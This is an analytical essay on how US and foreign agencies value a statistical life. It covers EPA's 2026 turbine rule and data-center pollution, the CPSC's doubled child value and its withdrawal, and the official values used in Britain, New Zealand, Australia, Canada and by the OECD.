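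In earlier analyses, EPA estimated how many tons of pollution a rule would remove and modelled the change in the air that people breathe. It then used epidemiological studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses that change would prevent, and multiplied the avoided deaths by its VSL. At $10.7 million per death, preventing 20 deaths a year would count as an annual benefit of $214 million. When full modelling was impractical, EPA multiplied the tons removed by a national average benefit per ton.

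For the turbine rule, EPA estimated emissions in tons and described the health effects in words, but it did not estimate the number of deaths or their dollar value. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reported that the analysis of the 2024 proposal had put the health benefits at up to $670 million.

That estimate doesn't apply to the final rule, because EPA weakened the rule. Columbia Law School's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* points out that the final version reduces nitrogen oxides by much less than the proposal would have. The proposal relied far more on selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. In the final version, EPA bases its limit on that process only for new large turbines that run at more than 45 percent of their annual capacity.

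The rule might increase pollution. EPA tightened some limits but relaxed the one for large, efficient turbines that run less often, and it does not know how many such turbines companies will build. It expects emissions to rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and to fall by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. Its yearly estimates from 2027 to 2032 add up to somewhere between a reduction of 765 tons and an increase of 220 tons.

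EPA did put dollar values on the effects on industry. Its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) reports net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate, because the more efficient turbines use less fuel. The calculation counts thirty years of fuel savings for each of these turbines built by 2032, but the cost of running pollution controls only up to 2032. This makes the rule look better than it would if both were counted over the same period.

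The savings come to between $4.8 million and $12.4 million a year when spread over the years of the analysis. At EPA's default VSL of about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars, that equals the value of preventing 0.4 to 1.1 deaths a year. The health effects of such small changes in emissions may well be smaller than that, but EPA published no estimate of deaths.

The decision did not change the legal basis of the turbine limits. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set the limits by comparing available technologies and their costs. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that the Act did not require a cost-benefit analysis in dollars. An executive order does require one, but courts do not enforce it, so EPA's new practice mainly affects White House review and the public case for or against a rule.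 Both can matter a great deal when an agency chooses which rules to write or repeal.

### The argument over EPA's reasons

EPA justifies the change mainly by arguing that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It lists uncertainties at nearly every step, from the link between pollution and death to the VSL itself, and argues that they have grown as the air has become cleaner. Bryan Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, published a reply the same month. Both have a professional stake in the method. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, and Krupnick has spent much of his career estimating what people will pay for lower risks.

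They point out that EPA had reported confidence intervals and alternative assumptions for decades. Following a 2002 recommendation from the National Academies, the agency also asked experts how uncertain they were about the link between fine particles and death, and used their answers in dozens of analyses. EPA was less careful in its public statements. When it tightened the fine-particle standard in 2024, it promised in a press release "up to" 4,500 deaths prevented and "up to" $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, but left out the lower estimates, which it could have included.

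Uncertainty about the VSL is also a weak reason for leaving it out. In the example of 20 deaths prevented, EPA's curve gives a benefit of about $33 million near its bottom and $490 million near its top. That range is too wide to settle many close decisions, but it excludes zero. Hubbell and Krupnick add that EPA did not apply the same standard to costs, still publishing dollar figures for them after only a few lines on their uncertainty.

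EPA has a stronger case against the benefit-per-ton shortcut. A ton of nitrogen oxides released upwind of a large city harms more people than a ton released in a remote area, and a national average hides the difference. Full air-quality modelling addresses much of this problem, but EPA also stopped assigning dollar values to its results.

EPA and its critics also disagree about air that already meets the national standards. EPA wants to investigate whether to treat benefits below those limits separately, since it regards the standards as the dividing line between clean air and unacceptable pollution. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that choosing an adequate margin of safety is a policy decision, and that expert reviews have repeatedly found no safe threshold for fine particles. In its 2024 rule, EPA cited evidence that the risk of death keeps falling linearly as concentrations drop below the standard,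 though it acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms per cubic metre, just under the new limit of 9. That uncertainty could justify reporting deaths prevented in cleaner air separately.

EPA also objects that cuts in fine particles and ozone supplied most of the benefits even of rules aimed at other pollutants. Circular A-4 tells agencies to count important side effects, good or bad, and EPA had counted both. In a 2010 rule on cement plants, for example, it counted the harm from extra carbon dioxide emissions. The objection is particularly weak for the turbine rule, because one of the main ways nitrogen oxides damage health is by forming ozone and fine particles.

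Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covered 277 VSL studies from 49 countries. Thirty new US studies appeared between 2009 and 2023. This is good evidence that economists can estimate a VSL, but it is weaker support for EPA's number, which uses none of those studies.

### What followed, up to December 2026

EPA administrator Lee Zeldin told a congressional hearing on 13 May 2026 that the agency was developing a more precise method. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting a number with "the support of the science advisory board". The old VSL had that support, and EPA has spent more than twenty years trying to replace it. If the new method needs the same kind of review, it could take a long time.

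Meanwhile the agency kept removing rules. In February it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and in September it rolled back the standards for power plants. These changes also affect ordinary air pollution, because they alter which cars people drive and which power plants run.

In *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future on 3 November 2026, Fann, Mork and Hubbell modelled these repeals together with a possible weakening of other vehicle pollution standards. They estimated 95,000 additional early deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. They valued the health benefits lost through the vehicle and power plant repeals at about $780 billion. For power plants alone, the lost health benefits were more than double EPA's estimate of the cost savings.

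Those results depend on methods that EPA now questions and that Hubbell helped to develop. Still, even without counting climate damage, the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal would have to be less than half as large as estimated for the repeal to break even. An analysis that leaves out health effects would show only the repeal's savings.

### Turbines and deaths from AI data centers

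The turbine rule covers turbines that power AI data centers. EPA names data processing and hosting among the affected industries, and the limits apply to turbines above a small minimum size whose construction began after 13 December 2024. Many data centers also draw power from the grid, and the rule also applies to new gas turbines at power plants.

The limit depends on the size of each turbine and how heavily its owner uses it. A new gas-fired turbine producing more than roughly 90 megawatts of electricity and running most of the time may emit 5 parts per million of nitrogen oxides. The limit for a medium-sized turbine in constant use is 15. A data center that installs several medium turbines instead of one large one could therefore face a limit three times as high, although its construction permit may require stricter controls. The rule also allows 25 parts per million for temporary turbines.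 Clark Hill, a law firm that advises on such permits, says this category covers small and medium turbines used for less than 24 months. The firm doubts that the rule's "low use" categories will suit data centers, which need intense power generation.

EPA may have underestimated how many of these turbines companies will build. It assumed 44 new turbines a year across all industries, based on construction from 2020 to 2024, and acknowledged that this might miss the recent growth in demand from data centers. In its 2020 inventory, only five of 4,365 turbines belonged to computing and data-processing firms.

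In *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated the health cost of pollution from US data centers. They counted emissions from power plants and from data centers' backup diesel generators, then used an EPA screening model to convert the pollution into illnesses, deaths and dollars. They found that by 2030 this pollution could cause as many as 1,300 early deaths and around $20 billion in total health costs a year. These are high-end projections that depend on how fast data centers grow and which fuels supply them. The screening model is also simpler than full air-quality modelling.

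If both figures describe the same scenario, the total is about $15 million per death, including the cost of illness. The 1,300 deaths alone would be worth $13.9 billion a year at EPA's default VSL and $18.5 billion at DOT's value for 2025, a gap of $4.6 billion that is partly due to different base years. Under EPA's 2026 practice, if a rule prevented all 1,300 deaths by reducing fine particles and ozone, the agency would assign no dollar value to preventing them.

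## The Consumer Product Safety Commission's doubled value for children

DOT, HHS and EPA use different values of a statistical life, but in their main estimates each applies one value to people of all ages. The CPSC broke with that practice in April 2024. In its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), it told its economists to value each prevented death of a child under 18 at $26.0 million, twice the $13.0 million for an adult (both in 2023 dollars). The commissioners approved the guidance three to two, according to a footnote in the Federal Register (2024). They withdrew it in February 2026.

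### What the guidance changed

In its reply to public comments, CPSC said it would double the value for children "in the primary estimate of benefits". Until then it had used higher child values only in sensitivity analyses, such as those for its 2022 rules on window cords and on dressers that tip over. When the commission withdrew the guidance, it wrongly stated in the Federal Register that the doubling had been "for purposes of sensitivity analysis".

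Suppose a rule costs $150 million and prevents the deaths of five children and five adults each year. With one value for everybody, the benefit is 10 × $13 million = $130 million, which is less than the cost. With the doubled value for children, the benefit is (5 × $26 million) + (5 × $13 million) = $195 million, which exceeds the cost.

The guidance also raised the adult value by switching from EPA's VSL to HHS's, which draws on newer studies. The CPSC put EPA's value at $11.0 million and HHS's at $12.3 million, in 2022 dollars. Doubling HHS's value for children therefore multiplied the benefit of preventing a child's death by about 2.2. The value of preventing injuries did not change, because the CPSC estimates injury costs with a separate model. DOT counts each injury as a fraction of the VSL, so a doubling there would also have raised the value of preventing injuries.

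### Four surveys of what parents would pay

Children don't earn wages, so hedonic wage studies cannot measure the value of protecting them. The CPSC relied instead on surveys that asked adults what they would pay to reduce a risk to themselves and to a child. It had commissioned a review of this research from the consulting firm Industrial Economics, which Raich, Baxter and colleagues (2018) published as *Valuing Reductions in Fatal Risks to Children*. Some of the same researchers updated it a year later (Robinson, Raich and colleagues, *Valuing children's fatality risk reductions*, 2019). The CPSC took its ratios from five publications, which rest on four surveys:

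| Survey | Respondents | Cause of death | Child value ÷ adult value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2008 | 1,906 parents | Respiratory illness, cancer, road accidents | 1.2 |
| Hattiesburg, Mississippi, 2002 | 610 parents | Skin cancer | 1.6, 2.3 and 2.9 |
| United States, 2007 | 2,018 adults, 967 of them parents | Contaminated food, car crashes | 2.0 |
| France, 2012 | 1,000 adults | Contaminated food | 2.8 |

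The CPSC chose 2 because it is roughly the midpoint between 1.2 and 2.9. This value represents the surveys fairly well, since their mean is 2.1 when the three Hattiesburg ratios are averaged first so that each survey counts once.

The top of the CPSC's range comes from the Hattiesburg survey and depends on the researchers' later adjustment for delay. Parents considered imaginary sun lotions that would cost $20 to $125 a year and reduce the risk of skin cancer, or of dying from it. Their answers implied that they would pay $19.63 a year for a 1-in-10,000 cut in their own risk of death and $31.61 for the same cut in their child's, a ratio of 1.6. Because skin cancer usually takes years to develop, the researchers also estimated what the same parents would pay to avoid an immediate risk. Those figures were $28.04 for themselves and $81.05 for their child, a ratio of 2.9.

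Survey respondents who understand the risks should be willing to pay about twice as much for twice the reduction in risk. Raich and colleagues found that responses came close to this proportion only in the national US survey and the French one. Those two surveys put the value for children at 2.0 and 2.8 times the value for adults, so relying on the best evidence would not have lowered the multiplier. In Milan, the difference between the values for children and adults was not statistically significant.

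A harder problem is that the surveys compare a child with the respondent, when ideally they would compare a child with another adult. People may pay more to protect any family member than to protect themselves. According to the 2018 review, respondents in the national US survey would pay 1.8 times as much to protect their child as to protect themselves, and 1.2 times as much to protect another adult in the household. That leaves a premium of about 1.6 for being a child. In a later survey on non-fatal illness by the same two researchers, the ratios were 3.0 and 2.5, which leaves a premium of only 1.2. The French respondents, however, valued another adult's safety about as much as their own. The usual adult VSL leaves out what relatives would pay, so the CPSC was comparing a child value that included family affection with an adult value that did not.

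Evidence from actual purchases is even more limited. One study of bicycle helmets found a higher value for adults than for children if every helmet lasts four years, but a higher value for children if their helmets last two years and adults' last eight. A study of car purchases found equal values at an income elasticity of 0.65 and a higher value for children at larger elasticities. Raich and colleagues set both studies aside because the studies' methods needed more testing.

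Robinson and colleagues advised analysts to test their results with higher values for children, but said more research was needed before such values could go into the main estimate. The CPSC relied on their work but went further than they had recommended.

### The case for a higher value

The CPSC mainly argued that using the adult value for children is also an assumption, and probably a worse one. An adult VSL measures what adults would pay for their own safety, and the theory doesn't imply that parents would pay the same for a child's. Every child-to-adult ratio in the table is above 1. If the true ratio is close to 2, a single VSL greatly understates the value of rules that protect children.

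Five of the eight commenters supported valuing children's risks differently, and three of those five endorsed doubling. One was Glenn Blomquist, an economist who has studied the question and found the multiplier consistent with his own assessments. Opponents objected that half the surveys came from abroad, but CPSC replied that dropping the Italian and French results would have raised the midpoint to 2.25.

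By a rough calculation, life expectancy can justify some premium for young children, but not a doubling up to age 18. An infant can expect to live 78.7 more years, and a 48-year-old, the average American adult, 33.5 more. Discounted at 2 percent a year, these become 39.7 and 24.2 years. If every year has the same value (the assumption behind a VSLY), preventing an infant's death is worth 1.6 times as much as preventing the adult's. With the same life expectancies, the ratio is about 1.4 at a 3 percent discount rate and 1.1 at 7 percent. It also falls as the child grows up.

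The commission also appealed to its mandate from Congress to give priority to protecting children. That mandate is a good reason to write more rules for children's products, but it isn't evidence of what anyone would pay for them. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, Commissioner Richard Trumka, who supported the change, said he expected it to produce more protective rules, and critics suspected that this was its purpose.

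### The 2026 withdrawal

The CPSC gave four grounds for withdrawing the guidance: inconsistency with other agencies, weak evidence, an arbitrary cut-off at 18, and the risk of losing in court. In a press release, CPSC (2026) also accused the previous leadership of "double-counting the lives of children", although the guidance counted each child's death once, at a higher value.

The commission was right that no other federal agency used a separate value for children. Executive Order 14215 had since ended the commission's freedom to differ by subjecting independent commissions to the White House review that already covered the president's own departments. In the Federal Register notice, the commission also argued that its earlier position conflicted with Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. This constitutional argument could outlast the one based on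 the order, since a later president can revoke an executive order but not Article II.

A commission bound by OMB's guidance must follow whichever version is in force. The restored 2003 version of Circular A-4 rules out the age adjustments that the 2023 version allowed. But both versions say that values for children should be at least as large as values for adults, so a commission could still cite that statement to justify showing a higher value for children as an alternative result.

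The second ground, thin evidence, is the strongest. There are only four surveys, compared with hundreds of estimates for adults, and none asked about the products the CPSC regulates. But the commission overstated its criticism. It described the samples as unrepresentative, though the US survey used a nationally representative sample and the French survey used a representative sample of French adults. It mentioned parents in Orlando, but the 2018 review had excluded the Orlando results on fatal risk from its range. It also said the surveys dealt only with deaths from illness, when two of them included road deaths.

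The commission's third objection was also partly mistaken. It said that the guidance had not defined a child, but the guidance applied the doubled value to anyone "younger than 18 years old". The sudden drop at that age is a weakness, however. Robinson pointed out in her comment that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday and then stay the same for life. Two of the surveys that Raich and colleagues reviewed found that parents would pay less as a child gets older, and two found no significant change. The CPSC had considered a gradual decline but doubted that it could forecast deaths for each year of age, since some of its rules rest on only a handful of recorded deaths. How the value declines with age hardly matters for many of its rules. The recorded victims of window cords, for instance, were all eight or younger.

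### The window-cord case and the risk in court

As its fourth ground, the CPSC cited its November 2022 rule that effectively banned accessible cords, which can strangle young children, on custom-made blinds and shades. Manufacturers had sued, and a federal appeals court had struck down the rule in September 2023. The CPSC is more vulnerable to such a challenge than EPA was with its turbine rule, because the CPSC's statute requires it to find that a rule's benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to its costs.

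In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Pan (2023) identified three faults in the CPSC's rule. The CPSC had based its estimate of benefits on 209 deaths and near-deaths without publishing the incident reports, so manufacturers could not check them. It had estimated costs from the prices of mass-produced blinds, even though custom blinds cost more on average and can sell for as much as $5,000. It had also given manufacturers only 180 days to comply, relying on one company's assurance that this was enough, although at least 401 commenters had disagreed and the CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years.

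None of these faults involved the VSL. In its withdrawal notice, the CPSC quoted a footnote in which the court complained about "the number of arithmetic mistakes". One calculation put 54.4 percent of 134,867 shipments at zero. Pan called most of the errors minor, and rejected several other challenges to the analysis because agencies must often make judgments under serious uncertainty. A court this deferential might well accept an unusual VSL that the agency had explained and opened to public comment. The decision is better evidence that courts will reject a rule when an agency hides its data or ignores an obvious problem with the rule's costs.

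Kniesner and Viscusi, writing for the Cato Institute in 2023, accused the CPSC of doubling the child value to justify this rule. The evidence doesn't fit that charge well, since the commission issued the rule four months before it published the draft guidance, and the rule's main estimate used one value for all ages. Their broader concern is still reasonable, because an agency that can choose its multiplier after seeing the costs can make almost any rule pass. Fixing the multiplier in advance, as the 2024 guidance did, offers some protection against this.

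### The "senior death discount"

EPA made the opposite adjustment in its Clear Skies analysis, assigning a lower value to older people. The age threshold was 70, as Seelye and Tierney reported in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (2003), not 65, as Kniesner and Viscusi wrote. EPA used the two values, $2.3 million for older people and $3.7 million for everyone else, only in an alternative calculation. A separate estimate used $6.1 million for everyone, according to the Federalist Society.

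Most of the reduction for older people therefore came from the lower starting value, which applied regardless of age. It accounted for $2.4 million of the $3.8 million drop from $6.1 million to $2.3 million. The age discount accounted for the other $1.4 million, but the protests were about the discount. EPA had been holding public meetings with older Americans about their environmental health, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* that activists used the meetings to protest the policy.

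Adam Finkel, a risk researcher who supported a separate value for children, told the CPSC that raising the value for children was quite different from lowering it for the elderly. He was right politically, since a premium for children doesn't directly insult anyone. The difference is smaller in a cost-benefit comparison, because when agencies rank rules by net benefits, doubling the value for children moves rules that mainly protect older people down the list, just as a discount for the elderly would.

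Wage studies give little support to either policy. In *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, Viscusi and Aldy (2008) estimated a VSL for 2000 of $3.7 million for American workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44, and $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62. An agency that followed both these estimates and the parental surveys would give a 17-year-old a very high value, an 18-year-old a very low one, and a 40-year-old a high one. The value would fall at 18 because it would be based on parents' survey answers before that birthday and on the worker's own choices afterwards.

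Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, call both agencies' adjustments inappropriate. They accept that willingness to pay varies with age but defend a single value as a fair way to treat people. Their position is therefore as much an ethical choice as the CPSC's was. An agency can make that choice visible by using one value in its main estimate and also reporting the results under other values. Kniesner and Viscusi report that in the window-cord analysis, the benefits remained below the costs even when the CPSC tripled the value for children.

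## Official values in other countries

Britain and Australia value a prevented death at less than a third of DOT's figure, and Canada at a little over half of it. New Zealand's value was close to Britain's and Australia's until April 2023, when its transport agency multiplied it by about two and a half. The table converts each value to 2022 US dollars at that year's average exchange rates.

| Place | Value in local money | Main evidence | 2022 US dollars | GDP per head, 2022 | Value ÷ GDP per head |
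|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (DOT) | $12.5 million (2022 prices) | Wages | $12.5 million | $77,000 | 162 |
| New Zealand | NZ$12.5 million (2023 manual) | Survey | $7.9 million | $48,000 | 165 |
| Canada | C$6.5 million (2007 prices) | Surveys and wages | $6.8 million | $55,000 | 124 |
| Australia | A$5.87 million (2025 prices) | Review of earlier studies | $3.7 million | $65,000 | 57 |
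| United Kingdom | £1.6 million (2010 prices) | Survey | $2.6 million | $46,000 | 57 |
| European Union | None; the OECD recommends $8.4 million | Surveys, wages and purchases | $8.4 million | $37,000 | – |

The conversions and incomes are approximate. Adjusted for inflation, the British value is about £2.1 million in 2022 and the Canadian value is C$8.8 million. The New Zealand value is as published. The EU row shows a value recommended by the OECD, and European analysts often take their values from handbooks for particular sectors. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, refers analysts to the European Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport.

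These differences could determine whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose an AI safety rule would prevent 100 deaths at a cost of $500 million in each of the five countries. It would pass in the United States, New Zealand and Canada but fail in Australia and Britain.

### Britain's value and the survey behind it

British officials call their VSL the value of a prevented fatality (VPF). *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising policies, says the VPF is not meant for emergencies or rescues. The manual doesn't give the number but refers analysts to a Department for Transport data book. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the value was £1 million in 1997 prices and that officials had updated it to £1.6 million in 2010 prices.

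The number comes from a survey that Carthy and colleagues published in 1999. In a study for a group of government bodies led by the Health and Safety Executive, Chilton and colleagues describe the survey's sample as "very small". Two of them, Chilton and Jones-Lee, had worked on the original survey.

Few people can say what they would pay to remove a tiny risk of death, so the survey used a "chained" method that splits the question in two. Respondents first say what they would pay to avoid a particular injury. Their responses to a gamble between that injury and death then show how much worse they think death is. If someone would pay £500 to avoid the injury and considers death 2,000 times worse, the implied VPF is £1 million.

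The question in each step is easier to answer than the original one, but the method multiplies the two answers, which also multiplies any imprecision in them. If the same person had treated death as 4,000 times worse, the VPF would have been £2 million. Critics of chaining argue that this produces extreme values, which have a large effect in a small sample. Chilton and colleagues accept that a new survey might have the same problem, but they report that better methods have cut the share of answers researchers discard as outliers to below 10 percent in health surveys.

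They also object that the survey is old, since using it today means assuming that British attitudes to safety have barely changed since the 1990s. They recommend a new, much larger survey, with a sample balanced by age, income and region. It would produce both the VPF and the values for years of life from the same answers.

This has not yet produced a new official value. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026), a paper accepted by the journal *Risk Analysis* in March, sets out a framework for deriving all three measures together but doesn't estimate them. The Treasury states in the 2026 manual that its values are averages from "representative samples of the population", which appears to conflict with what Chilton and colleagues wrote about the survey.

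### Britain's separate value for a year of good health

Britain also has an official value for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the measure that HHS uses in its sensitivity tests. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (Livermore 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament in March 2025, gives it as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. The 2018 manual valued both a QALY and an ordinary year of life at £60,000.

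The health service often applies a much lower value. NICE, which advises on the treatments the National Health Service should fund, was generally using £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in May 2025, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). The health department uses £70,000 when it appraises policies. A year of good health could therefore count for 2.3 to 3.5 times as much in a policy appraisal as in a decision about a drug. The difference may be justified, because NICE advises on spending from a limited budget, and money for one drug comes out of other patients' treatment.

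The value also depends on whether an agency counts deaths or years of life lost. At £1.6 million per death and £60,000 per year, preventing a death is worth the same as about 27 years of life, however many years the person had left. The Office of Health Economics' *Two numbers, one decision* cites a 2025 estimate of the cost of deaths from extra summer heat in London. The same deaths cost £987 million using a VSL and £453 million using a value per life year.

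Existing research doesn't easily settle what a year of life is worth. Chilton and colleagues found published values ranging from £216 to £230,113 for a year of life and from £970 to £912,835 for a QALY. Only three studies of each kind were British. Some results clustered near £60,000 and others between £30,000 and £40,000, but the studies differed so much in method and date that the team chose not to average them.

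### New Zealand's new survey

In April 2023 New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, raised its VSL from NZ$4.88 million to NZ$12.5 million. Greater Auckland's *New values of time and life* (2023) notes that the change appeared in a new edition of NZTA's *Monetised benefits and costs manual*, without a press release. Planners use the manual's values to calculate the benefits of road and other land transport projects. Version 1.7.4 has applied since August 2025, and NZTA also publishes factors for updating the values.

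The increase came from a new survey. NZTA says it commissioned the survey because people's preferences and survey methods had changed since the last studies, and because its evidence on the reliability of journey times dated from 2001. Researchers interviewed 7,817 people face to face, according to *New Zealanders statistically value a life at $12.5M NZD*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In early tests, respondents chose between two routes that differed in several ways. If people regularly choose a more expensive but safer route, the researchers can work out how much they will pay for the extra safety.

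The results are in NZTA's *Monetised benefits and costs manual (MBCM) parameter values*. On average, a respondent would pay NZ$4.30 for each death prevented. Multiplying that by everyone who would pay gives the national value, which the researchers put at between NZ$8.1 million and NZ$16.9 million:

- NZ$4.30 × about 1.9 million payers = NZ$8.1 million
- NZ$4.30 × about 3.9 million payers = NZ$16.9 million

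New Zealand has roughly 1.9 million households and 3.9 million adults, so the range appears to depend on whether respondents answered for their household or only for themselves. The official NZ$12.5 million is exactly halfway between the two results. Interviewing thousands more people would reduce the statistical error around the NZ$4.30, but it wouldn't show whether respondents had their household's money or only their own in mind, a difference that can by itself double the value.

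The size of the new value surprised some economists. The research institute NZIER noted in *The value of safety improvements* (2023) that the new value is many times what an average New Zealander earns in a lifetime. Such a gap is normal for a value based on willingness to pay.

### What the change did to roads and speed limits

NZTA raised the value of travel time in the same edition. The value of an hour of commuting by car rose from NZ$7.80 to NZ$19.53, a factor of 2.50, compared with 2.56 for the VSL. Avoiding an hour of congestion can now count for as much as NZ$36.18.

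Both increases raise the estimated benefits of a new road. Suppose a road costs NZ$100 million and, at the old values, would save commuting time worth NZ$40 million and prevent deaths valued at NZ$20 million. With total benefits of NZ$60 million, it would have failed a cost-benefit test. At the new values its benefits are about NZ$151 million, so it passes. Many projects could now pass the test, but the transport budget did not grow to match. The ranking of projects within that budget would change less, because the values of time and safety rose by almost the same proportion. Projects with other kinds of benefit, such as lower fuel costs, would tend to rank lower than before.

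For a lower speed limit, the two increases nearly cancel out, because slower traffic saves lives but costs time. The break-even point is the number of hours that drivers can lose for each death prevented:

- Old values: NZ$4.88 million ÷ NZ$7.80 = 626,000 hours
- New values: NZ$12.5 million ÷ NZ$19.53 = 640,000 hours

A lower speed limit that adds 500,000 hours of commuting per death prevented would pass under both the old and new values, while one that adds 800,000 hours would fail under both. If NZTA had updated only the VSL, the break-even point would have risen to 1.6 million hours, and the case for lower limits would have looked far stronger. Injuries and other kinds of trips complicate a real assessment, but a regulator that updates its VSL should also check whether its values for costs are equally out of date.

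### Australia and Canada

In the early 2000s, Australian analysts usually valued a death at about A$1.0 million, based on forty years of lost income plus medical costs. In 2003 the economist Peter Abelson departed from this method and suggested a "conservative" A$2.5 million, according to the Economic Society of Australia's *The Value of Statistical Life* (2024). The government's regulatory office then commissioned an update from him. It adopted his new figure of A$3.5 million in 2008, according to Abelson's *The value of life revisited* (2024).

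That figure is still the basis of Australian policy. In *Value of statistical life* (2026), the Office of Impact Analysis, which oversees these analyses, raises it in line with wages to A$5.87 million in 2025 dollars. The office calls the underlying estimates "now dated" but the best available. It tells analysts to test their results by varying the costs and the number of lives saved, and advises against "arbitrary changes to the VSL", but DOT and HHS publish low and high values of the VSL for analysts to use in such tests.

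Abelson also proposed lower values for older people, calculated from their remaining years. At the current value of A$253,000 per year of life and his discount rate of 3 percent, someone with 12 years left would be valued at about A$2.5 million, less than half the standard figure. US agencies abandoned that kind of adjustment after protests in 2003.

In Canada, every federal department must use the same value. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy on Cost-Benefit Analysis* allows other values only for testing results. In *Canada's Cost-Benefit Analysis Guide for Regulatory Proposals*, the secretariat sets the value at C$6.5 million in 2007 dollars and has departments update it with the consumer price index, so it doesn't rise with Canadians' real incomes.

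The C$6.5 million comes from Chestnut and De Civita (2009), in *Economic Valuation of Mortality Risk Reduction*. They averaged the Canadian surveys, averaged the Canadian studies of actual behaviour, and took the midpoint of the two averages. They also recommended a low value of C$3.5 million and a high value of C$9.5 million, and thought either could be defended as a main estimate. Chestnut's earlier review had reached about the same value after inflation, C$5.2 million in 1996 dollars, or about C$6.5 million in 2007 dollars.

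### The OECD's recommended values

The OECD published a new set of base values in 2025, drawn from the review of 277 studies that Hubbell and Krupnick cited against EPA. The review contains more than 4,000 estimates, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. The OECD based its recommendations only on estimates from 2009 to 2023 and gave more weight to the statistically precise ones.

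The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the average value of a statistical life at $7.1 million for OECD countries, $8.4 million for the EU and $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars. Its worked examples suggest that the OECD adjusts these figures for local purchasing power. If so, the EU value would be lower at market exchange rates, so the table gives no multiple of income for the EU.

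These values are 54 percent higher for member countries and 65 percent higher for the EU than the ones the OECD recommended in 2012, which come to $4.6 million and $5.1 million after adjustment for inflation and income growth. Part of the increase comes from a change in method. In 2012 the OECD used only surveys and recommended the median estimate, to limit the influence of a few very high results. It now also uses wage studies and other evidence from behaviour, removes extreme results, and recommends the mean. The new calculation uses none of the 2012 data, so the comparison can't show whether people have come to value their safety more.

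For a single country without good studies of its own, the OECD recommends scaling the group's value in proportion to income, which means an income elasticity of 1. For rich countries, it suggests also testing an elasticity of 0.5. This can make a large difference for countries with extreme incomes, such as Luxembourg, whose value falls from $19.2 million to $12.1 million. The OECD advises against any adjustment for age, including a higher value for children, because the evidence isn't robust enough.

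### How much of the gap income explains

If the VSL rises in proportion to income, every country's value should be the same multiple of its GDP per head. Exchange rates don't affect this multiple, because a country's VSL and GDP per head are in the same currency. DOT's value is 162 times US GDP per head and New Zealand's is 165 times its own, so income accounts for the whole gap between them. Before 2023, New Zealand's multiple was about 64.

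Income explains less of the other gaps. Scaled down for Canadian income, DOT's $12.5 million would be $8.9 million, so income explains nearly two thirds of the gap with Canada's $6.8 million. The same calculation gives $7.5 million for Britain, where the official value is $2.6 million, and $10.6 million for Australia, where it is $3.7 million. Income therefore explains about half of the gap with Britain and about a fifth of the gap with Australia.

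Income differences could explain the British value only if the elasticity were about 3, and the Australian value only if it were about 7, but the highest overall estimates that DOT considered in 2013 were around 1.5.

DOT's value may be an unfair starting point, because it is well above the OECD's $8.5 million for the United States. Scaling the OECD value by income gives $5.3 million for New Zealand and $6.1 million for Canada, both below those countries' official values. It gives $5.1 million for Britain and $7.2 million for Australia, about twice what those governments use. Britain's and Australia's values therefore look low whichever US value is used, but whether Canada's and New Zealand's look low depends on which US value is right.

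The OECD's results don't follow income closely. Its EU and US values are almost equal, although Americans have much higher incomes. The OECD suspects that other differences between the studies explain this. For a household on the median income, the order reverses, to $7.4 million in the EU and $6.8 million in the United States, because American incomes are more unequal.

### Surveys, old evidence and official caution

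DOT relies entirely on wage studies, while Britain and New Zealand rely on surveys, so the type of evidence is an obvious possible explanation for the difference in their values. Canadian research gives this explanation some support. The highest results from studies of behaviour there were C$9.0 million and C$9.9 million, and the lower of the survey results was close to C$3.5 million. If Canada had used only wage studies, as DOT does, its value would probably be higher.

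Other evidence suggests that surveys don't generally produce lower values. Across its whole dataset, the OECD found no significant difference between values from surveys and values from studies of behaviour, though the particular type of survey or wage study might still affect the result. The Australian office cites research in which people said in surveys that they would pay more than they actually would, which would make survey values too high. New Zealand's official value, the highest outside the United States, came from a survey. Britain's low figure is better explained by the particular survey it used than by its use of surveys in general.

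The age of the evidence seems to matter more. New Zealand's value rose by a factor of 2.56 when the agency replaced its old survey, and the OECD's rose by more than half when it used new data. DOT's rose by 44 percent when the department changed its list of studies in 2013. Britain still relies on evidence from the 1990s, and Australia on a 2007 review. But old evidence doesn't always mean a low value. EPA's studies are older than either country's, and its figure is close to DOT's.

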